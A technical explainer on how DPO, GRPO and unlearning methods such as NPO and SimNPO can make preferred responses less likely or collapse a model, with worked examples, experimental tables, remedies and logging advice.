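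Written feedback can reduce the number of expert judgments needed. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert explained each grade, and the researchers trained the grader to reproduce the explanations as well as the scores. With 3,000 graded samples at the start and 1,500 more in each round, this method achieved about 80% of the possible improvement for Qwen and all of it for Haiku. For Haiku, it used about a tenth of the samples that training directly on the expert's scores required. When Qwen's grader was trained on scores alone, overoptimisation returned within 200 steps of every update, even with far more samples.

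These results come from one or two runs per method, with a model as the expert. At ten minutes per sample, human experts would need 500 hours for the first 3,000. Ye and Benton tried choosing the samples on which the grader was least certain or disagreed most with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

New comparisons are most useful before the policy has deteriorated. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies trained further from an overoptimised checkpoint rarely recovered, even with a better reward model.

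## When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can rank every pair correctly while making the chosen responses much less likely. Suppose that β is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of −5 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −15. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1, so the loss is 0.31, well below its starting value of 0.69. Yet the policy is about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response than before training, and over three million times less likely to write the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can decrease even when both responses become less likely.

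Razin and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, say that likelihood displacement has occurred when training has lowered both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must have become more likely. The loss does not show whether the displacement is benign, meaning that those responses are as good as the chosen one (for example, paraphrases of it), or catastrophic, meaning that they are much worse.

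DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, so displacement is probably often harmless in general chat. It is riskier on tasks where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. However, DPO on delta pairs raised Olmo 3's mathematics scores.

### How "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

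Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how displacement happens. In this example, the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−1, −2) for "Yes", and the tokens' starting probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

In one preference pair, "No" is preferred to "Never". The quickest way to widen the gap between their logits is to move the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, (2, 1) − (2, 2) = (0, −1). A step of length 1 in this direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 2.

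| Length of step | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The loss falls at every step and "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. The first coordinate, which might represent a negative answer, is the same for "No" and "Never", so it cancels in the subtraction. This leaves only the second coordinate, and moving down along it favors "Yes" most.

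If the preference is instead for "No" over "Yes", the difference between their vectors is (3, 3). A step of length 1 in that direction gives "No" a probability of 72%, "Never" 28% and "Yes" less than 0.1%. "No" still loses some probability to "Never", but the two words have similar meanings, so this displacement is benign.

The example keeps the token vectors fixed. Training also changes them, which directly raises "No" and lowers "Never", so the outcome in a real model depends on whether this effect is stronger than the one in the example. Razin and colleagues prove that when the chosen response is one token, its log-probability rises less, or falls more, the larger the dot product between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. The same happens if the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. Their proof simplifies by treating the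 hidden embeddings as freely adjustable numbers.

### Tests with one prompt and one token

The same researchers looked for this effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the model to give the chosen token, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs. Variants of a word differ only in capitalization or a leading space.

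| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No" | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
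| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

As in the worked example, displacement was benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings and catastrophic when they had similar ones.

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples, long responses or the SFT stage. In these tests, displacement occurred with a single training example and one-token responses, and it also occurred without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO. Displacement therefore requires none of these factors, although more data can make it worse, for instance when the response chosen for one prompt is rejected for another.

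### The CHES score

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings that the model computes along the way. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from this, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H is the sum of a response's hidden embeddings, one for each token the model predicts, then

CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − H_chosen · H_chosen

If H_chosen = (3, 1), a rejected response with H = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and one with H = (−1, 2) scores −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means the two responses are more similar and, according to the theory, leads to more displacement.

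Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset and no training. To test them, the researchers ranked a public preference dataset by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more displacement it showed. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply reduced the likelihood of the chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

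The score also depends on length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have a positive dot product with one another, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. Filtering data by the raw score would therefore tend to keep pairs with longer chosen responses and train the policy to write longer responses. A length-normalised version avoids this.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

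Razin and colleagues then used the standard DPO procedure to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better than answers, and a reward model broke ties. The training did not reward helpfulness.

On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

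The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training on such a pair lowers the probability of what the two refusals have in common, which makes compliance more likely. These pairs also had high CHES scores, as did pairs of two compliant answers. Training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

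In this experiment, training on pairs of good refusals undid much of the model's earlier safety training, even though the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one. This matters for anyone who samples pairs from a model that already behaves fairly well.

### The squeezing effect

Similar responses can cause displacement, but so can training that lowers the probability of a response that was already unlikely. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that builds on joint work with Danica Sutherland.

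It follows from the softmax. If p is a response's current probability, a step of strength s against one response lowers its logit by s × (1 − p) and raises every other response's logit by s × p. The most likely response therefore gets the largest boost. In the toy case from the first section, two steps with s = 2 against the wrong answer D have this effect:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
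| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| After two steps | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.0004 |

In the second step, D's probability is already below 1%, so almost all of the 18 percentage points A gains come from B and C, even though B is as good as A and nobody rejected it.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) restate Ren and Sutherland's proof that one such step always lowers the probability of the rejected answer and raises that of the most likely other answer. They also reproduce the effect in a small three-class classifier. After they trained it towards the first class, pushing down the probability of the second also lowered that of the third.

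DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, which offsets part of this. The two effects cancel for as long as the responses share the same opening tokens. At the first token that differs, they change only the logits of the two competing tokens. After that, the rejected response's tokens follow text that doesn't appear in the chosen one, so the update only lowers their probability. Because the network shares its parameters across contexts, this can also damage its predictions in other contexts.

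The DPO weight should limit this, since it shrinks once the policy ranks a pair correctly. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, the weight is often too weak when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a very low probability.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured squeezing in Pythia-410M, a small open model. After DPO on a standard dialogue dataset, the average log-probability of chosen responses had fallen by 11.9. A fall of that size makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The average for rejected responses had fallen by 26.4, while the log-probability of the model's own most likely output had risen by 5.9.

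### How far the chosen responses fall

The size of the drop varies between models. In the same experiments, the chosen responses' log-probability fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size trained on the same data. On a second dataset, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more likely. All these runs made five or six passes over the data, so a normal run with one pass may show less displacement.

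Once the probability of a chosen response starts to fall, it rarely recovers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual responses over four passes through the training data. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. With the paper's own loss, SquareDPO, the figure was 4.21%. This loss ties a response more tightly to the reference model as the response's probability falls.

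Some researchers regard the decline as unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument based on KL divergence. The average log-ratio of responses sampled from the reference model is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it can never be positive. Any training that changes the policy must therefore make the reference model's own responses less likely on average.

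This argument applies best when the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, for instance because SFT trained it to imitate them. It doesn't prove that better-than-average responses must become less likely. In the toy case with β = 1, both good answers become more likely even though the best policy's log-ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, average −0.25.

### How β affects collapse

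A small β allows displacement to go further, because each pair's weight shrinks more slowly as the gap between its two log-ratios grows. The weight falls to 0.05 at a gap of 29 when β = 0.1, but at a gap of nearly 1,500 when β = 0.002.

*GAW-PO* tested a range of β values and found that standard DPO did best near 0.02. On the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, the tests went down to 0.002, where the model trained with standard DPO lost almost all its ability in mathematics, reasoning, programming and answering questions.

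The paper's control experiments suggest that training against rejected responses causes most of this damage. GAW-PO gives each token of a rejected response its own weight between 0 and 1. The weight is small if lowering that token's probability would interfere with learning the chosen response. One control gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, and another gave the tokens random weights. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. All runs with weights used β = 0.002.

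| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 39.9 |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 41.0 |
| Random weights on rejected tokens | 44.5 |
| Same weight on every rejected token | 45.7 |
| GAW-PO | 47.8 |

Roughly halving the push against rejected responses turned a near-total collapse into a clear improvement. Choosing the tokens carefully added about two more points, with the largest gain in programming. A β of 0.002 is therefore not harmful in itself, at least in this setting. The evidence is benchmark scores, so its link to falling log-probabilities is indirect.

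In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) ran DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger pressure, although in the DPO formula a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Across the LLaMA-2-7B runs, the DPO margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic questions, and the run with the largest margin was among the worst at logic.

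Pollanen also reports hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on earlier settings as well as the final one. Mistral-7B did worse at logic after 200 steps with β = 0.02 followed by 200 with β = 0.01 than after 200 steps with β = 0.01 alone. Its average logic score over five runs was −0.12 instead of 0.29, where a positive score means the model favours correct answers. But the first schedule was twice as long, so the extra training could explain the difference. The logic test had only three questions, and near the sensitive values of β the random seed could decide whether the score was positive. This evidence is too weak to justify a β schedule, but the variation between seeds is a good reason to repeat promising runs with several of them.

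### The same fault in GRPO

GRPO doesn't use preference pairs, but it lowers the probability of every token in a response with a below-average reward. If a solution to a mathematics problem has nine correct steps and one mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of all ten, which can also make a correct solution with the same nine steps less likely.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They had small models write eight solutions per question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these questions, they made a single GRPO update, starting from the same model each time. On many questions the correct solutions became only slightly more likely, and on some they became less likely. The effect was strongest when the incorrect solutions were nearly right, or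 had the right answer in the wrong format.

Dropping the updates against incorrect solutions usually made the correct ones much more likely, but it also lowered average accuracy by 1.3%. These updates are therefore worth keeping in some form. The paper's method, NTHR, reduces the penalty only on the tokens where it most lowers the likelihood of correct solutions. It improved mathematics scores in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

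The consequences are worse for models that call a search engine several times before they answer. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases in the training of a Qwen2.5 model. At first the reward rises while the probability of correct responses stays flat. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability falls slowly while the reward keeps rising. Then the probability drops sharply, the gradients grow very large and the reward collapses. All four models trained for the paper, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps.

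Search agents are vulnerable because a good first search often precedes a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised those searches. Search results also make the model's next words less certain, because the model did not write them. As the responses become less likely, each update against them has a stronger effect, so the decline speeds up.

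In these runs, entropy rose before the collapse, and the output eventually turned into random tokens. Squeezing lowers entropy by concentrating probability on a single response. A monitor that checks only for falling entropy would miss the failure in search agents.

One proposed remedy adds a penalty whenever a response with an average or better reward becomes less likely. The penalty is applied separately to each action, such as a search, and only to the tokens whose probability fell. With a penalty weight of 0.2, none of the four models collapsed. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. The 7-billion-parameter base model's average score on seven question-answering tests rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.350 comes from the best checkpoint before collapse in an earlier project, which allowed one more turn per question.

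### Comparing the remedies

Filtering out pairs with similar responses worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO on these raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. A team with few pairs may not have enough left after such a cut. Using responses from many different models, labelled by people, also avoided displacement.

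An easier remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, so that training also raises the chosen response's log-probability directly. Unlike the DPO weight, the term's upward push doesn't shrink as the margin grows. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term with length-normalised DPO, and the chosen responses' log-probability stayed roughly flat. The paper includes no test of the same setup without the term, so it is uncertain how much the term contributed.

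DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the correction inside the margin:

loss = −log σ(β × (ℓ_chosen − ℓ_rejected − λ × max(0, −ℓ_chosen)))

The extra term is zero unless the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one give a loss of 1.70, compared with 0.31 without the term. The policy can no longer achieve a low loss by making both responses less likely.

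On-policy pairs have mixed effects. The policy can plausibly write both responses, so training rarely has to push down something that is already very unlikely, which should reduce squeezing. But two samples from the same model are often similar, and displacement occurred in the refusal experiment even though its pairs were on-policy. It also occurs in GRPO, which samples from the current policy. The safest rejected response seems to be one that the policy could have written but that differs from the chosen response in the respect that matters.

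Gating reduces the push against a rejected response once it has become unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on s, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

A rejected response with s = 0.15 keeps 92% of its influence, while one with s = 0.05 keeps 8%. The table compares this method with several others on Pythia-410M. The last column covers responses unrelated to the pair.

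| Method | Change in the gap between chosen and rejected | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both chosen and rejected responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift (same reduction for every rejected response) | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (holds implicit rewards near a target) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
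| DPO with gating | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

All values are changes in log-probability. IPO and gating produced the same gap, but gating did far less damage elsewhere. The second row shows Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy, which first raises the probability of the rejected responses so that DPO doesn't start with very unlikely ones. It made no difference to the chosen responses here.

Gating also made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that it produces better answers is weaker. AI judges preferred the gated models' responses in 52 to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts, so a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance.

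Some other methods need more computation or a different optimiser. Calculating GAW-PO's token weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though a team can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data. Luo and colleagues change the optimiser so that it computes each gradient from a slightly shifted copy of the model's output layer. This made chosen responses more likely in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B with almost no extra computation.

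New losses deserve some scepticism. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original after a correction for the number of tests. A sensible first step is to remove pairs in which both responses do the same thing, and the next is to add an SFT term if the chosen responses still become less likely. Gating is worth trying if unrelated responses are also becoming less likely.

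### Which log-probabilities to log

DPO code already computes the log-probabilities of both responses in every pair, so logging them separately takes no extra computation. The margin and the ranking accuracy are not enough, because both can improve while the chosen responses become very unlikely. It helps to record the share of chosen responses whose log-probability has fallen as well as the average log-probability, since a few long responses can dominate the average when log-probabilities are summed over whole sequences.

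To find out where the probability went, a team needs some responses from outside the pairs. Ren tracked 14 kinds of response to 500 training prompts, including rewordings and ungrammatical text. A smaller set is enough for routine monitoring:

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen responses | A steady fall from the reference model's value |
| Log-probability of rejected responses | A continuing fall after the policy already ranks the pairs correctly |
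| Log-probability of the policy's most likely response | A rise while chosen responses fall, which suggests squeezing |
| Log-probability of rewordings of the chosen response | A fall together with the chosen response, which means the displacement may not be benign |
| Log-probability of responses with the opposite meaning | Any sustained rise |
| Log-probability of good responses to unrelated prompts | A large fall |

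Ren found that rewordings of the training answers became more likely early in ordinary SFT and less likely later, as the model learned the answers' exact wording. An SFT term in the loss could have the same effect.

If the chosen responses are becoming less likely, the next step is to sample from the policy and measure the behaviour training was supposed to change. A few hundred samples would have made the drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate obvious.

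For GRPO, the equivalent check is to save some correct responses and compute their log-probability before and after each group of updates. In the search-agent runs, this log-probability started to fall about 60 steps before the reward did.

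## Training on rejected answers alone

A developer sometimes knows what a model should stop writing but has no better answer to replace it with. A publisher may object that the model can recite a novel, or someone may ask for their private details to be removed. Zhang and colleagues point out that privacy laws in the European Union and California let people demand the deletion of such details. Retraining the model without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but doing so for every request would be far too expensive. Machine unlearning instead fine-tunes the existing model to approximate the result of retraining.

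The developer starts with a forget set of prompts and answers to remove, and usually a retain set of examples of what the model should still know. The goal is to match a model retrained on everything except the forget set. Each prompt in the forget set has a rejected answer but no chosen one, so DPO doesn't apply directly.

### Gradient ascent

SFT lowers the loss −log π(y | x) on an example answer. The obvious way to train on a rejected answer is to raise this loss by gradient ascent, which is the same as minimising log π(y | x).

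Training on rejected answers alone lowers their log-probability, which has no lower bound, so the training has no natural end. The updates also don't fade as an answer becomes rare. If the answer is a single token with probability p, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the model gives the answer half the time and 0.9999 when it gives it one time in ten thousand. The strongest updates therefore act against answers that the model almost never gives. Because all prompts share the same parameters, these updates also change how the model responds to everything else. The unweighted baseline in the original DPO experiments had the same flaw.

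Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model moves quickly away from its starting point, its general ability drops to zero, and it writes repeated words or gibberish. Even the forgetting improves only briefly before it gets worse, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble the retrained model either.

### From DPO to NPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) starts from the DPO loss, −log σ(β × ℓ_chosen − β × ℓ_rejected), and drops the chosen response. With ℓ for the log-ratio of the unwanted answer, and a constant factor of 2/β in front, this leaves

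loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × ℓ) = (2/β) × log(1 + (π / π_ref)^β)

Dropping the chosen answer's term from the DPO loss is equivalent to running DPO with an imaginary chosen answer whose log-ratio stays at zero. The loss approaches zero as the rejected answer's probability does, but never becomes negative.

The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

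which is the same as 2σ(β × ℓ). The factor of 2/β makes the weight exactly 1 at the start, when the policy and the reference model agree.

| Log-ratio of the unwanted answer | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.01 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1 |
| −50 | 0.013 | 0.76 | 1 |
| −100 | 0.0001 | 0.54 | 1 |

A log-ratio of −10 means the whole answer has become 22,000 times less likely. For an answer of 50 tokens, that is an average fall of only 18% per token, so it makes sense that NPO still pushes at about half strength. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere and NPO turns into gradient ascent, so a very small β removes the protection.

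DPO's weight depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, not on how far the rejected response alone has fallen. If β is 0.1 and both responses have a log-ratio of −50, the margin is zero and DPO's weight is still 0.50, its starting value. NPO's weight for the same rejected response is 1.3% of its starting value. In DPO, a fall in the chosen response can therefore sustain the push against the rejected one, which can't happen in NPO.

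### How fast the two methods diverge

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a model away from its starting point far more slowly than gradient ascent does. Over t updates, the distance grows in proportion to t with gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of t with NPO. As a simplified example, suppose that an update at full weight always lowers the answer's log-ratio by 0.1.

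| Updates | Log-ratio, gradient ascent | Log-ratio, NPO with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −8 |
| 1,000 | −100 | −29 |
| 10,000 | −1,000 | −53 |

The two methods hardly differ over the first hundred updates. NPO also never stops completely, so it delays the divergence without ruling it out.

The theorem covers logistic regression with two classes, which is much simpler than a language model. It requires at least as many dimensions as there are examples to forget, and the examples must be nearly at right angles, so that forgetting one barely affects the rest. Questions about the same person overlap far more. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the language model experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients. If the weights of all the examples shrink together, AdamW may partly cancel the slowdown. The theorem concerns how far the parameters move, not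 how much useful knowledge the model loses, so the case for NPO depends mainly on experiments.

### Forgetting invented authors

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, tests unlearning on 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one. Since no pretraining data mentions these authors, researchers can build the retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the original model on every author except those to be forgotten. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget some of them.

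They scored each model on forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, the average probability of five false answers to a question divided by the probability of a true one, all adjusted for length. If the false answers average 0.2 and the true one has 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A statistical test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model across many questions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models' ratios followed the same distribution. The researchers counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is fairly generous, because a high p-value means only that the test detected no clear difference, and the test covers only one aspect of the model's behaviour.

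Model utility combines nine measures of the model's retained knowledge about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. It is a harmonic mean, so a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero.

| Share forgotten | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | Several methods passed 0.05; NPO's forget quality was nearly perfect |
| 5% (10 authors) | Only versions of NPO passed |
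| 10% (20 authors) | Only NPO with a retain loss passed and kept most of its utility |
| 20% and 30% | Only NPO with a retain loss passed |
| 50% | NPO with a retain loss reached about 0.001, or above 0.05 with a retain weight of 5 |
| 90% | NPO with a retain loss passed with a retain weight of 12 |

With the larger retain weights, utility stayed above 0.55 when the model was trained to forget either 50% or 90% of the authors. Beyond 10%, however, the researchers still measured forget quality only on the original 20 authors, so at 90% they had no direct measure for most of the 180 authors the model was supposed to forget.

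When the model had to forget only two authors, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply, even with a retain loss. Stopping early can prevent the damage, but the right stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern. NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes and stayed there.

The retain loss is ordinary SFT on the retain set, added to the forgetting loss with its own weight. As expected, a larger weight raised utility. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, but forget quality was lower again at a weight of 5. The researchers suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then answers questions about a forgotten author fluently but wrongly, as the retrained model does. Fluent false answers count as a success on this benchmark, but they could be a serious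 problem in a product.

### DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO with the original answers as the rejected responses and variations on "I don't know" as the chosen ones. The resulting models tended to answer ordinary questions about the world with "I don't know" too. SFT on the same replies had a similar effect.

This result is weak evidence about DPO as an alignment method. Every pair trained the model to do nearly the same thing, which was to admit ignorance rather than answer, and the model did so too widely. In a normal preference dataset, the chosen responses differ from prompt to prompt and contain useful content. The scoring also put DPO at a disadvantage because it compared the model with a retrained one, which guesses when asked about an unknown author instead of admitting ignorance. A developer who wants an honest refusal might well prefer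 DPO's answers, provided the training data also includes enough ordinary questions with real answers to limit refusals.

DPO with a retain loss was also stable in a smaller experiment with an artificial classification task. Errors on the retained data rose slowly and then levelled off, much as with NPO, whereas gradient ascent diverged. All the DPO runs on TOFU used β = 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show how much better DPO could have done with other settings.

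### Later methods

NPO's weight starts at 1 for every answer, so its first updates match those of gradient ascent. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that much of NPO's damage to utility happens in this early phase. It also found that NPO forgot longer answers better than shorter ones. When the model had to forget 5% of TOFU, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half.

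Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does for preference pairs:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × a − γ)

Here a is that average, and γ is normally zero. The weight now depends on how likely the answer is rather than on how far its probability has fallen. With β = 2.5, for example, an answer whose tokens typically have a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.87, while one whose tokens are typically at 10% gets 0.006. Each weight is then divided by the answer's length. SimNPO therefore trains only weakly on answers that the model was never likely to give.

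The table shows the results for forgetting 5% of TOFU, averaged over five runs. The last column measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones on questions about the invented authors it should still know.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Match on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
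| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO with a retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO's lead in forget quality is smaller than it looks, because both values are p-values far above 0.05. The last column is more worrying. With NPO, the model's answers about the authors it was supposed to remember became about half as accurate, yet utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 because scores for real authors and general facts barely changed. Evaluations of unlearning should therefore check knowledge close to the forgotten material separately.

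Including a retain loss or leaving it out can matter more than choosing between NPO and SimNPO. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a version of SimNPO without a retain loss, and the results above don't apply to that version.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, report much greater damage from NPO on the same 5% task, with utility falling from 0.76 to 0.11. Their starting score was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Fan and colleagues. They blame the damage on NPO suppressing every word of an answer. If the answer gives the city where an author was born, only the city's name is private, while the rest of the sentence is ordinary English needed for other answers.

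The method first separates unwanted words from general ones. Either GPT-4 does this directly, or a small language model predicts each hidden word from the rest of the sentence, and the words it predicts correctly count as general. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words had limited benefit, and utility still fell by 74%. The general words also became less likely, although the loss did not directly penalize them. Adding an SFT term on the general words slowed the decline considerably.

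The full method also replaces NPO's log-probabilities with logits. A word's probability can fall because its own logit falls or because the logits of other words rise, but raising other logits disturbs words unrelated to the task. Training on the unwanted word's logit lowers it directly, without rewarding increases in the others. The method kept most of the model's utility at a similar forget quality.

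### Forgotten content can persist

A model that no longer reproduces a text may still retain information from it. Fan and colleagues tested this with the News part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. Higher scores in the table mean the model reproduces more of the text or answers more questions about it correctly.

| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
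|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO almost eliminated recitation but removed little of the underlying knowledge. The model lost more knowledge of the articles it was meant to retain than of those it was meant to forget.

Later training can also bring forgotten content back. Fan and colleagues found that such training reduced forget quality for both methods, though more slowly for SimNPO. This kind of unlearning is therefore better understood as suppression than deletion. It may be enough to stop a model from producing a piece of text in normal use, but it is weak evidence that the information is gone. This matters for legal requests and even more for dangerous knowledge. Developers who release a model's weights can't control how others train it further.

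With NPO or a similar method, the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set is a useful early warning. Zhang and colleagues found that it rose very quickly with gradient ascent, but rose slowly and then stabilised with NPO. The best models had moderate values, so a larger divergence doesn't mean better forgetting. Checking accuracy on closely related questions after every pass, and reading a few answers to unrelated prompts, would reveal most of the damage described here.

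### Learning mathematics from wrong answers

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, training on rejected answers alone can improve a model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems with known solutions. For each problem the model wrote eight answers, and a program marked them right or wrong. In one run they trained the model only on the right answers, and in another only on the wrong ones. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

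| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model trained on wrong answers never received an update towards a correct solution, yet it nearly matched PPO and GRPO. A second model, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, reached 94.0% after training on wrong answers, close to the 94.5% the original model scored with reasoning on. This suggests that the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

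Performance with this method declined noticeably after several hundred updates. The combined version in the last row did not decline, so even a small amount of training on correct answers seems to help keep the model stable.

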